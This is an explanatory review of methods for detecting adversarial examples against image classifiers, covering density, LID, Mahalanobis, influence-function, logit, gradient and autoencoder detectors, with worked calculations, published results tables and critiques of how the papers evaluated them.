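Suppose that four passes with dropout on give an image of a real gibbon the "gibbon" probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and give an attacked image of a panda 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The variance is 0.00125 for the gibbon and 0.125 for the panda, which is 100 times as high. The method is based on Gal and Ghahramani's result that a network with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, in which disagreement between plausible versions of the model measures uncertainty.

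The two scores detect different attacks. Feinman and colleagues tried two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10, one that stops as soon as the label changes and one that continues well past the decision boundary. The version that stops raised the uncertainty of 83.4% of images and lowered the density of 76.4%. The version that continues lowered the density of 98.8% but raised the uncertainty of only 4.0%. An image so far past the boundary gets the same wrong label whichever units dropout removes, so its predictions vary even less than those for the original.

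The main test used FGSM, JSMA, CW and both versions of BIM. It also included a noisy copy of each image, labelled harmless, with a random perturbation of the same size as the attack's. This makes the test harder, because a detector that flags any noise would raise many false alarms. The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for single attacks ranged from 0.722 for FGSM to 0.954 for the longer version of BIM.

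Feinman and colleagues' abstract describes their method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. This is true of the density and uncertainty scores but not of the detector that combines them, because its logistic regression was trained on examples of every attack in the test. They themselves criticised Metzen's detector for needing attacked images in training.

The uncertainty score also requires a network with dropout. *Adversarial Examples* describes this as a severe restriction because batch normalisation, a newer technique, prevents overfitting better than dropout.

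### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density can miss differences in how a point's neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a clean point and an adversarial point that have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. But the neighbours are spread out differently, so the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

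LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Let F(r) be the share of the data within distance r of the input. LID is the value that

r · F′(r) / F(r)

approaches as r shrinks to zero. If the data fill an m-dimensional region evenly, F(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ and the formula gives exactly m. On a flat sheet, for example, doubling the distance takes in four times as many points, so the LID is 2.

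In practice, a detector estimates LID from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / (mean of log(rᵢ / r_k)).

If a point's three nearest neighbours (k = 3) are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their natural logarithms are −1.386, −0.693 and 0, and the mean is −0.693. The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the negative reciprocal of that mean, about 1.44. With distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, the logarithms are −0.288, −0.134 and 0, the mean is −0.140, and the LID is about 7.1.

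The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases. In the first case, the neighbours appear gradually as the distance grows, as they would around a point on a line or a sheet. In the second, all three lie between distances 3 and 4, which is typical of high-dimensional spaces, where nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. If points were spread evenly through a ball, about 37% would fall within half the radius in 1.44 dimensions, but less than 1% in 7.1 dimensions. Only the ratios between the distances matter, so distances of 10, 20 and 40 also give 1.44.

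Ma and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial examples should have a high LID. First, clean images vary in relatively few ways, while an attack can change every pixel independently and so uses many more dimensions. Second, the neighbours of an attacked image tend to come from more than one class, and together they spread over more dimensions than the images of a single class.

Their detector works as follows:

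1. It draws a random batch of 100 clean training images.
2. At each layer of the network, it finds the input's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in the batch and estimates the LID from the distances between activations.
3. It combines the estimates from all the layers by logistic regression.

Ma and colleagues trained the regression on clean, noisy and attacked images, again labelling the noisy ones as harmless. They also used the attacks to choose k, picking the value with the highest average AUROC across all the attacks, and chose the bandwidth for kernel density in the same way.

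Ma and colleagues compared LID with kernel density and dropout uncertainty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using a fast gradient attack, both versions of BIM, JSMA and CW. LID had the highest AUROC in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack. Against CW, it reached 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN, compared with 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907 for the other two scores combined. Some margins were small, although Ma and colleagues describe them all as large. Against the version of BIM that stops at the decision boundary, LID reached 0.825 on CIFAR-10 and dropout uncertainty reached 0.816.

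Dropout uncertainty also did well against the longer version of BIM on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.973, although this attack usually makes the network's predictions more stable. The regression had been trained on the same attack, so it could learn to treat low uncertainty as a sign of attack. When Ma and colleagues trained it on the fast gradient attack instead, the AUROC fell to 0.027, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. The attacks in the training set can therefore determine whether a high or a low score counts as a warning.

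### The Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density, as Feinman and colleagues use it, treats every direction alike. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, however, and a shift that is normal in one direction may be extraordinary in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take this into account by using the Mahalanobis distance. For an input x and a class c, its square is

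d²(x, c) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the vector of activations, μ_c is the average vector for clean training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary around their class averages. Suppose that two activations vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 5 in the first gives a squared distance of 0.25, and the same shift in the second gives 25. The detector calculates d² for every class and keeps the smallest value.

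All classes share one covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues justify this by a connection with the softmax function, which turns a classifier's logits into probabilities. If the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all the classes have the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as a softmax. They infer that the activations of a trained softmax classifier might follow such distributions. This doesn't strictly follow, because other distributions lead to the same form. They also found that assigning each test image to the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as the network itself, which is better support.

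Two additions improve the score. Before measuring the distance, the detector shifts every pixel slightly to bring the input closer to its nearest class, which can widen the gap between clean and abnormal inputs. This is the FGSM step used for the opposite purpose. The detector also measures the distance at several layers and adds up the results with weights from a logistic regression. For DeepFool examples, earlier layers often gave a better score than the last one. With LID, however, only the last few layers separated attacked from clean images in Ma's test with CW on CIFAR-10.

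Lee and colleagues tested the detector on a 34-layer residual network and a 100-layer DenseNet, fitting the regression on 10% of the test images and measuring AUROC on the rest. The residual network gave these results for LID and the Mahalanobis detector:

| Dataset and detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LID | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
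| CIFAR-100, LID | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.720 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.853 | 0.918 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. The Mahalanobis detector did better than LID in nearly every test. An exception was the DeepFool attack on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where LID scored 0.851 and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.834.

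The paper's introduction gives detection rates of 82.9% and 95.8% for CW on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, but the results section reports almost the same figures as AUROC, which is a much easier standard to meet. In their version of Feinman's detector, Lee and colleagues also replaced dropout uncertainty with the network's highest class probability. Their low figures for this baseline, such as 0.559 against CW on CIFAR-10, therefore do not show how well the original detector would have done.

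It is also unclear how much of the advantage over LID comes from the distance itself, because the tests on attacks used both additions. But Lee and colleagues did test the components separately on a related task, detecting pictures of house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for them. At a 5% false positive rate, the plain distance detected 54.51% of these pictures and the full method detected 96.42%.

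### Influence functions and nearest neighbours

LID and the Mahalanobis distance depend only on where an input's activations lie. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) also consider which training images support the network's prediction. For a clean input, they expect the most supportive images to be among its nearest neighbours. If an attack makes the network classify a panda as a gibbon, the most supportive images (probably gibbons) may lie far from the input.

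An influence function estimates how the loss on an input x would change if a training image z counted slightly more in training:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how this gradient changes with the weights. If a change of weights that reduces the loss on the training image z also reduces the loss on x, the influence is negative and z is called "helpful". If the influence is positive, z is called "harmful".

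The detector, called NNIF, picks the M most helpful and M most harmful training images, where M is between 10 and 500. It then sorts the whole training set by distance from the input and records each selected image's distance and rank. For a clean image of a gibbon, the most helpful training images might rank 2nd, 5th and 11th, while for an attacked image of a panda they might rank in the thousands. A logistic regression then uses these distances and ranks to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

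In a test with DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 0.998, the same as all four sets of measurements together. The ranks of the harmful images alone gave only 0.661. Cohen and colleagues explain that harmful images usually belong to a different class from the input, whether or not someone has attacked it, so their ranks are high in both cases. They point out that a defender could therefore drop the regression and set a threshold on the distances to the helpful images.

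Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on 34-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, CW and EAD, a variant of CW that also limits the L1 distance. Besides LID and the Mahalanobis detector, the comparison included deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), a method by Papernot and McDaniel that checks whether an input's neighbours have the same label as the network's prediction. Cohen and colleagues turned it into a supervised detector by adding a logistic regression. NNIF had the highest AUROC, or shared it, in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack. Part of the results were:

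| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-100, FGSM | CIFAR-100, DeepFool | CIFAR-100, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.878 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.937 | 0.767 | 0.938 |
| LID | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.516 | 0.678 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.621 | 0.744 |
| NNIF | >0.999 | 0.993 | 0.995 | >0.999 | 0.772 | 0.965 |

Influence functions are slow to calculate, so Cohen and colleagues considered only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images for each test image. If this affected NNIF's results, it probably made them worse, because some of the most helpful images would have been missing.

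### Where the scores fail

A particular weakness of kernel density is that it depends on the choice of bandwidth, σ. If σ is too small, the estimate has a spike at each training image and gaps in between, so a clean input that falls into a gap looks abnormal. If σ is too large, the estimate is nearly flat and differs little between clean and attacked inputs. Ma and colleagues found the best values to be 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. In Feinman's formula, a training image at distance 1 would add 0.93 to the sum with the MNIST value and less than a millionth with the CIFAR-10 value. A defender therefore has to choose the bandwidth separately for each network and dataset. LID's results changed less when Ma and colleagues varied the number of neighbours.

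High-dimensional activations cause a different problem for the Mahalanobis detector, which needs their covariance matrix. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 activations, so this matrix would have more than four billion entries. Lee and colleagues avoid this by averaging the values in each channel, which leaves 64 numbers and a matrix of 4,096 entries. But averaging discards the position of each activation, so a perturbation that raises a channel's values in one corner and lowers them equally in another would not change the average.

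Detection can become much harder when a dataset has many classes. In Cohen's tests against CW, LID's AUROC fell from 0.978 on CIFAR-10 to 0.678 on CIFAR-100, and the Mahalanobis detector's fell from 0.965 to 0.744. LID's small batches may be part of the reason. A random batch of 100 images contains about ten images of each class in CIFAR-10 but only about one in CIFAR-100. Nearly all the neighbours of a clean CIFAR-100 image therefore come from other classes, which is supposed to be a sign of an attack. Ma and colleagues found that batches of 1,000 images improved detection, but they tested only datasets with ten classes.

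With more classes, the Mahalanobis detector has fewer training images for estimating each class average. The assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix also becomes less plausible, because a hundred classes are unlikely to vary in the same way, but a separate matrix for each class would be hard to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the last hidden layer of Lee's residual network has 512 activations. With fewer images than activations, the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse, so the distance can't be calculated.

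Very small perturbations, such as DeepFool's, can be hard to detect. DeepFool moves an image only just across the nearest decision boundary, where its activations may resemble those of an ambiguous clean image. In Cohen's tests on CIFAR-100, LID detected DeepFool examples hardly better than chance, and even NNIF scored only 0.772. All four detectors did much better on FGSM examples from the same dataset.

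Perturbation size is not the only factor, though. In Feinman's tests on CIFAR-10, FGSM changed images by an average L2 distance of 2.74 and BIM, when it stopped at the decision boundary, by 0.48, yet the detector did worse against FGSM. This may be partly because Feinman and colleagues required their detector to tell FGSM's perturbation from random noise of the same size. Cohen and colleagues compared attacked images only with clean ones, so a detector that mostly reacts to noise could score well in their test and badly in Feinman's.

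Results for the same detector also vary widely between papers. Against CW on CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC was 0.989 in Ma's tests, 0.822 on Lee's residual network and 0.978 in Cohen's tests. Lee and Cohen both used 34-layer residual networks, so differences in attack settings or network training probably explain much of the gap between their results. Against CW on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.918 in Lee's own tests and 0.744 in Cohen's. These differences are larger than many of those between detectors within a single paper. Ranking detectors by figures from separate papers is therefore risky, especially as each group ran its competitors' methods itself and found its own to be the best overall.

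All these AUROC figures, except the reversed result for dropout uncertainty, come from detectors trained on the same attack they were tested on. The figures are usually lower for attacks the detector has not trained on. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found LID ineffective when the attacker generated the examples on another network.

### LID and Mahalanobis in later research

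LID and the Mahalanobis detector became the standard baselines for new detectors. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, compared both with a detector that examines how activity flows through the network. They suspected that attacks use connections that training has barely strengthened. Their detector keeps only these connections, weights each one by the activation passing through it, and summarises how the resulting graph is connected. A support vector machine then classifies the summary. They tested the detector against PGD, CW and an attack that uses only the classifier's decisions, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. It had a higher AUROC than both baselines on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where the results were similar.

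More recent work on unsupervised detectors often compares them with other detectors. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) lists DkNN, deep neural rejection and feature squeezing as the baselines for its experiments. The original versions of all three need no attacked images. Beating them is weak evidence that a new detector would also beat LID or the Mahalanobis detector.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) develop the Mahalanobis distance further in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, using it to detect adversarial examples as well as machine-written text, watermarks and false statements by language models. They object to Lee's shared covariance matrix and to the usual way of estimating it, because a few corrupted training samples can distort the estimate. Lee and colleagues had reported that their detector still recognised foreign images well when some training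 labels were random, but that test did not involve attacks.

Zhang and colleagues give each class its own covariance matrix, the entrywise product of a shared matrix and a class-specific one. This lets the classes differ in shape while sharing information, which should help when each class has few images. To limit the effect of corrupted data, one version fits the matrix to the most compact subset of the samples and ignores the rest. Another discards individual activation values and keeps the remainder of each sample. Both versions first reduce the number of dimensions with a random projection, because large covariance matrices are slow to estimate and numerically unstable. The detector is still supervised, because its last step is a classifier trained on the distances of both clean and attacked samples.

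## Detectors that use logits or gradients

The detectors in the previous section store a lot of data for comparison, such as training images or a covariance matrix for each layer. Detectors that use logits or gradients need much less. A classifier already computes logits for every input, one per class, so a detector for CIFAR-10 has only ten numbers to examine. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in each training step, and the detector can reduce the result to one number per layer. However, an attack works by changing the classifier's output, so it may also be able to make that output look normal.

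### Small networks trained on logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed rejecting inputs whose highest class probability is low, as a baseline for recognising errors and unfamiliar images. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) argue that the logits contain more information than the probabilities, because the softmax discards their absolute size. For example, the logits 12, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as 5, −3 and −4, because the differences between them are the same.

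Aigrain and Detyniecki's measurements on MNIST support the argument. The highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, 10.8 for BIM examples, 8.8 for FGSM examples and 3.4 for DeepFool examples. They suggest that an attack can raise the probability of a wrong class more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's own logit.

Their detector, Introspection-Net, is a network with three layers of 128 units that reads the logits and predicts whether the classifier's answer is correct. They trained it on 5,000 clean images and 700 examples of each of eight kinds of failure. Three of these were attacks. The others were errors caused by a black patch on the image, two kinds of random noise, and pictures from two other datasets. The AUROC against the three attacks was:

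| Dataset and detector | BIM | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, highest probability | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.981 |
| MNIST, Introspection-Net | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10, highest probability | 0.144 | 0.895 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, Introspection-Net | 0.979 | 0.944 | 0.890 |

The 0.144 means that the classifier was usually more confident about BIM examples than about clean images, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs tends to reject clean images before BIM examples. The highest class probability alone detects DeepFool examples well because the classifier is unsure about them.

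Some of these AUROC figures overstate how well the detector would work in use. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, Introspection-Net also accepted 7.3% of BIM examples, 55.7% of FGSM examples and 71.6% of DeepFool examples. It had been trained on examples from all three attacks, and Aigrain and Detyniecki list the need for such examples among its main drawbacks.

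### Reconstructions and second classifiers

Hendrycks and Gimpel also attached a decoder to the classifier to reconstruct the input image from the classifier's internal values. They then gave a small detector both the reconstruction and the classifier's outputs. If the classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, the reconstruction may match the input poorly even when the probability of "gibbon" is high.

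Monteiro and colleagues instead trained a support vector machine on the outputs of two different classifiers for clean and attacked inputs. The method assumes that different models make different mistakes on the same attacked image. The ensemble detector described in the first section compares the two models' probabilities for a single class, whereas a trained detector can use all the outputs. It can therefore learn that two classifiers often disagree about cats and dogs but hardly ever about cats and lorries. The method is weak against attacks that transfer between classifiers, because if both choose the same wrong class, the detector has little evidence of an attack.

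### The noise test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, get a second output from the same classifier by adding random noise to the input. They expect an attack's perturbation to fit one particular image so closely that noise partly undoes it. The logits of an attacked panda should then move back towards "panda", while those of a real gibbon should not move towards any class in particular. The test has five steps:

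1. Run the classifier on the input x and note the predicted class y.
2. For every other class z, calculate the gap between the logits, f_z(x) − f_y(x). It is negative because y has the highest logit.
3. Add random noise to x many times and calculate the average shift in each gap.
4. Standardise each shift: score = (shift − μ) / σ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same shift for clean training images of class y, with a separate pair of values for each rival class z.
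5. Flag the input if any score reaches the threshold for its pair of classes.

Suppose the classifier labels two images "gibbon", a real gibbon and an attacked panda. For clean gibbons, noise shifts the gap to "panda" by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the gap to "cat" by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Image | Rival class | Gap without noise | Average gap with noise | Shift | Score |
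|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gibbon | Panda | −4.0 | −3.7 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Real gibbon | Cat | −8.0 | −7.9 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| Attacked panda | Panda | −4.0 | −2.6 | 1.4 | 4.00 |
| Attacked panda | Cat | −8.0 | −7.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 3 for both pairs, the test flags only the attacked panda. That image's average gap to "panda" stays negative even with noise, so a detector that relied on a change in the predicted class would probably miss it. The high score also suggests that "panda" is the original class, and Roth and colleagues use this to correct the label.

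Their experiments support the explanation. When they added noise to attacked images, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class, although it never became the highest. Attacked images were also farther from the nearest class boundary than clean ones, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, which ruled out the simpler explanation that they are unstable because they lie closer to a boundary.

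Only the test's scores are "completely attack agnostic", the phrase Roth and colleagues use for the whole test. The means and standard deviations come from clean training data, but the thresholds come from a held-out set of clean and attacked images. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate at a false positive rate below 1%, or below 5% in some experiments. Clean images would be enough to set a single threshold. But ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, each with its own threshold, and many combinations of thresholds produce the same false positive rate, so attacked images are needed to find the combination that detects the most. A defender could instead allow every pair the same share of false alarms, but the published figures do not show how well that would work.

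The main attack was PGD, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of attacked images for a wide residual network, at a false positive rate of 0.2%. For two smaller networks it detected 95.0% and 93.8%, at false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. On ImageNet, detection rates for five networks ranged from 99.6% to 99.9%, and false positive rates from 0.3% to 1.9%.

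Roth and colleagues also tried two attacks they had not used for calibration, on one of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks. The test detected 96.1% of examples from an L2 version of PGD at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of CW examples at a rate of 4.8%. These are strong results for a test that uses only logits, but an attacker who expects the noise can look for perturbations that survive it.

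A related detector by Hu, Yu and colleagues combines noise with gradients. According to Debbi's *CausAdv* (2024), it checks an image for two properties of natural images. The prediction should be stable under random noise, and the image should lie close to a class boundary, which the detector measures by counting the gradient steps needed to change the class. The two checks complement each other because an attack that pushes an image deep into the wrong class makes the prediction more stable but also moves the image further from the boundary. Debbi objects that the detector raises many false alarms and that counting the steps takes a lot of computation.

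### Gradients for the predicted class

In training, the gradient shows how the weights should change to bring the output closer to the correct label. A deployed classifier has no correct label to compare with, so a detector that uses the loss gradient needs a substitute. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, use the classifier's own prediction:

1. The classifier predicts a class y for the input.
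2. The detector blurs the input slightly and runs the classifier on the blurred version.
3. It calculates the loss of this second output, treating y as the correct label.
4. A backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.
5. The detector adds up the absolute values of the gradient in each layer, and a logistic regression turns these sums into a probability that the classifier is wrong.

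The gradient starts at the output, where its entry for class y is the difference between the predicted probability and 1. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked image of a panda a "gibbon" probability of 99%, and blurring removes enough of the perturbation to reduce this to 60%. The difference grows from 0.01 to 0.40. The backward pass carries this difference through the network, so the gradient tends to grow in every layer. For a clean image of a gibbon, slight blurring should change the probability very little.

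This signal can be very small when the model is very confident in its mistake. If the attacked panda still gets a "gibbon" probability of 99.99% after blurring, the difference is only 0.0001, which is smaller than for many clean images. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) reports a similar problem for detection without blurring. Attacked inputs mostly had larger gradients than their clean originals, but the longer version of BIM made the gradients smaller, just as it lowers dropout uncertainty. The paper's detector therefore also uses the direction of the gradients. It measures cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their length, and feeds it to a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked inputs.

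Lust and Condurache trained and tested GraN on one attack at a time, using Ma's networks and attack settings. They compared its AUROC with that of LID:

| Dataset and detector | FGSM | BIM, stops at boundary | BIM, continues | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LID | >0.999 | 0.997 | >0.999 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| MNIST, GraN | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 0.992 | 0.822 | >0.999 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
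| CIFAR-10, GraN | 0.988 | 0.847 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| SVHN, LID | >0.999 | 0.873 | >0.999 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| SVHN, GraN | >0.999 | 0.919 | >0.999 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

GraN did worse than LID on MNIST but about as well or better on the other two datasets, although its logistic regression for CIFAR-10 has only 35 parameters. It also did well against the longer version of BIM. This may be because blurring reduced the classifier's confidence, or because the regression learned to treat small gradients as a sign of an attack, as a regression can also do with low dropout uncertainty.

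GraN also detects ordinary mistakes on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and 0.919 on SVHN. Like Introspection-Net, it detects wrong predictions in general. This is useful to an operator who wants to reject every unreliable answer, but an alarm doesn't mean that someone has tampered with the input.

*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a gradient detector that needs no adversarial examples for training. It measures how fast the classifier's outputs change as the pixels change, which requires no label, and its threshold allows about 5% false alarms on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD examples, and all examples from the CW attack and the Boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions. However, the attacks in this test changed each image only until the classifier misclassified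 it, so the images probably lay just past the class boundary, where the outputs tend to change quickly. The detector may do worse against attacks that push images further past the boundary.

Besides the size of the gradient, a detector can use its consistency around an input, as *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does. The idea is that a network behaves almost linearly near an adversarial example but not near a clean image. Because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, the gradient should vary less around the adversarial example.

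### AdvCheck

*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measures the gradient at a single layer, usually the one between the convolutional and fully connected layers. This "local gradient" is how much the predicted class's score changes with each activation in that layer. Its values were up to a thousand times as large for attacked images as for clean ones.

This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of the score as the value before the softmax. One of the paper's networks is a 20-layer residual network, which usually has only one linear layer after the point of measurement. The gradient of a logit at that point is that layer's weights for the predicted class, so it would be the same for every image with the same predicted class. The difference makes more sense if the score was the probability after the softmax, because the gradient of a probability p scales roughly with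 p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for p = 0.6 and 0.0001 for p = 0.9999. AdvCheck would then mainly measure how unsure the classifier is, and it could miss a very confident mistake.

Chen and colleagues trained AdvCheck on 10 to 15 clean images and 200 to 300 images that the classifier got wrong after they added random noise. They assume that such errors affect the local gradient the same way attacks do. AdvCheck trains on altered images but not on adversarial examples, so it is neither supervised nor unsupervised in the usual sense.

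They tested it with eight attacks on six networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Detection rates ranged from 92.85% to 100%, and false positive rates from 0% to 5%. On the CIFAR-10 version of VGG19, for example, it detected 98.15% of FGSM examples and 99.85% of PGD examples with no false positives.

Several features of the test make these figures less impressive than they look:

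- One of the eight attacks adds uniform noise until the classifier makes a mistake, which is almost how Chen and colleagues produced the training data.
- Their version of AutoAttack combined FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation (a single pattern that works on many images) instead of the standard set. It fooled the classifiers less often than PGD alone.
- FGSM, BIM and PGD could change each pixel by 20% to 30% of its full range, compared with about 3% in Roth's tests on CIFAR-10.
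- The attacked images came from the classifier's own training set, where its predictions are usually more confident than on new images.

### Gradients for a label that fits no image

*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) calculates the gradient for an artificial label that marks every class as correct at once, instead of using the predicted class as the label. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a classifier that is confident in one class and rules out the others gives many "wrong" answers. High confidence therefore does not make the gradient vanish, whereas in GraN it can.

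They hypothesize that the gradient measures how much the network would have to change to represent an input properly, so unusual inputs should produce larger gradients. The mathematical argument assumes that learned features are orthogonal and combine linearly. Real networks may not meet either assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the argument.

The detector records the squared size of the gradient for each set of weights and passes these numbers to a network with 40 hidden units. This network is trained on clean and attacked images. The main tests used CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for an 18-layer residual network. The last row comes from a separate comparison of labels, which did not include AutoAttack.

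| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.760 | 0.928 | 0.960 |
| Gradient, all classes as label | 0.935 | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.971 | 0.993 |
| Gradient, predicted class as label | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.976 | not tested |

The Mahalanobis detector's drop from BIM to PGD is odd because the two attacks had the same limit and step size and differed mainly in the number of steps, 100 for BIM and 10 for PGD. Lee, Lehman and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector's need for tuning. Both attacks were also fairly weak, since the classifier still labelled 22% of images correctly under BIM and 27% under PGD.

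The comparison of labels is more directly relevant to the problem of confident mistakes. Using the predicted class instead of all classes lowered the AUROC against BIM from 0.962 to 0.888, but raised it slightly against CW, from 0.971 to 0.976. BIM was more likely to produce confident mistakes because it kept increasing the loss for up to 100 steps, while CW did not require the wrong class to lead by any margin. The lower AUROC against BIM therefore fits the explanation, although the comparison covers only one network.

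## Denoising or simplifying the input and comparing the results

Nearly all the detectors described so far learn something from attacked images, even if only a few weights or thresholds. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, argue for training on clean images alone. Training on attacked images forces the defender to model the attacker. A detector fitted to one way of making adversarial examples is unlikely to recognise another, and the defender can't collect examples of attacks not yet invented. The defender already has plenty of clean images in the classifier's training set, and a detector that models only these isn't tied to any attack.

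Meng and Chen add that even the strength of a single attack can matter. They read Metzen's experiments as showing that a detector trained on slight perturbations raised many false alarms, while one trained on strong perturbations missed slight ones. Metzen's results are less clear-cut, since one detector trained on strong perturbations still did fairly well on slight ones. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, also object to the burden of generating large numbers of adversarial examples.

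The argument applies only to what a detector learns from data. Its designers still choose the denoiser, the distance measure and the settings, often after seeing how well these work against known attacks.

Most detectors in this section share the hypothesis that a harmless change to an image, such as removing a little noise, should leave the prediction for a clean image stable but disturb the prediction for an adversarial one. For example, a classifier still recognizes a gibbon after slight smoothing, but it labels an attacked panda "gibbon" only because of fine detail, which smoothing may remove. Roth's noise test uses the same idea but adds noise, whereas most of these detectors remove detail.

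### MagNet

MagNet uses autoencoders, which are networks that turn an image into an internal representation and then reconstruct the image from it. Meng and Chen train them on clean images only, so they should reconstruct clean images well and other images badly. The first score is the reconstruction error,

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖,

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output for the input x. MagNet can use both the L1 and the L2 norm, because L2 reacts more strongly to a few large differences and L1 gives every difference the same weight.

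As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes, reconstruction error alone works only if the perturbation is large. The second score therefore measures how much the victim classifier's prediction changes. MagNet runs the classifier on x and on ae(x) and compares the two sets of class probabilities, P and Q, by their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

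The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities can change little even if its logits change a lot. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs the logits 20 and 5 for an input, and 12 and 9 for the input's reconstruction. The probability of the first class falls only from almost 1 to 0.95. MagNet therefore divides all logits by a temperature T before calculating the probabilities. With T = 10, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.57, which is much easier to detect.

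Meng and Chen set MagNet's thresholds using clean images that the autoencoders had not trained on. For MNIST, they used two reconstruction-error detectors and allowed each a false positive rate of 0.1%. For CIFAR-10, they allowed 0.5% for one reconstruction-error detector and 1% for each of two detectors that compare predictions, at temperatures of 10 and 40. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it, so the combined false positive rate on those images was at most 0.2% for MNIST and 2.5% for CIFAR-10.

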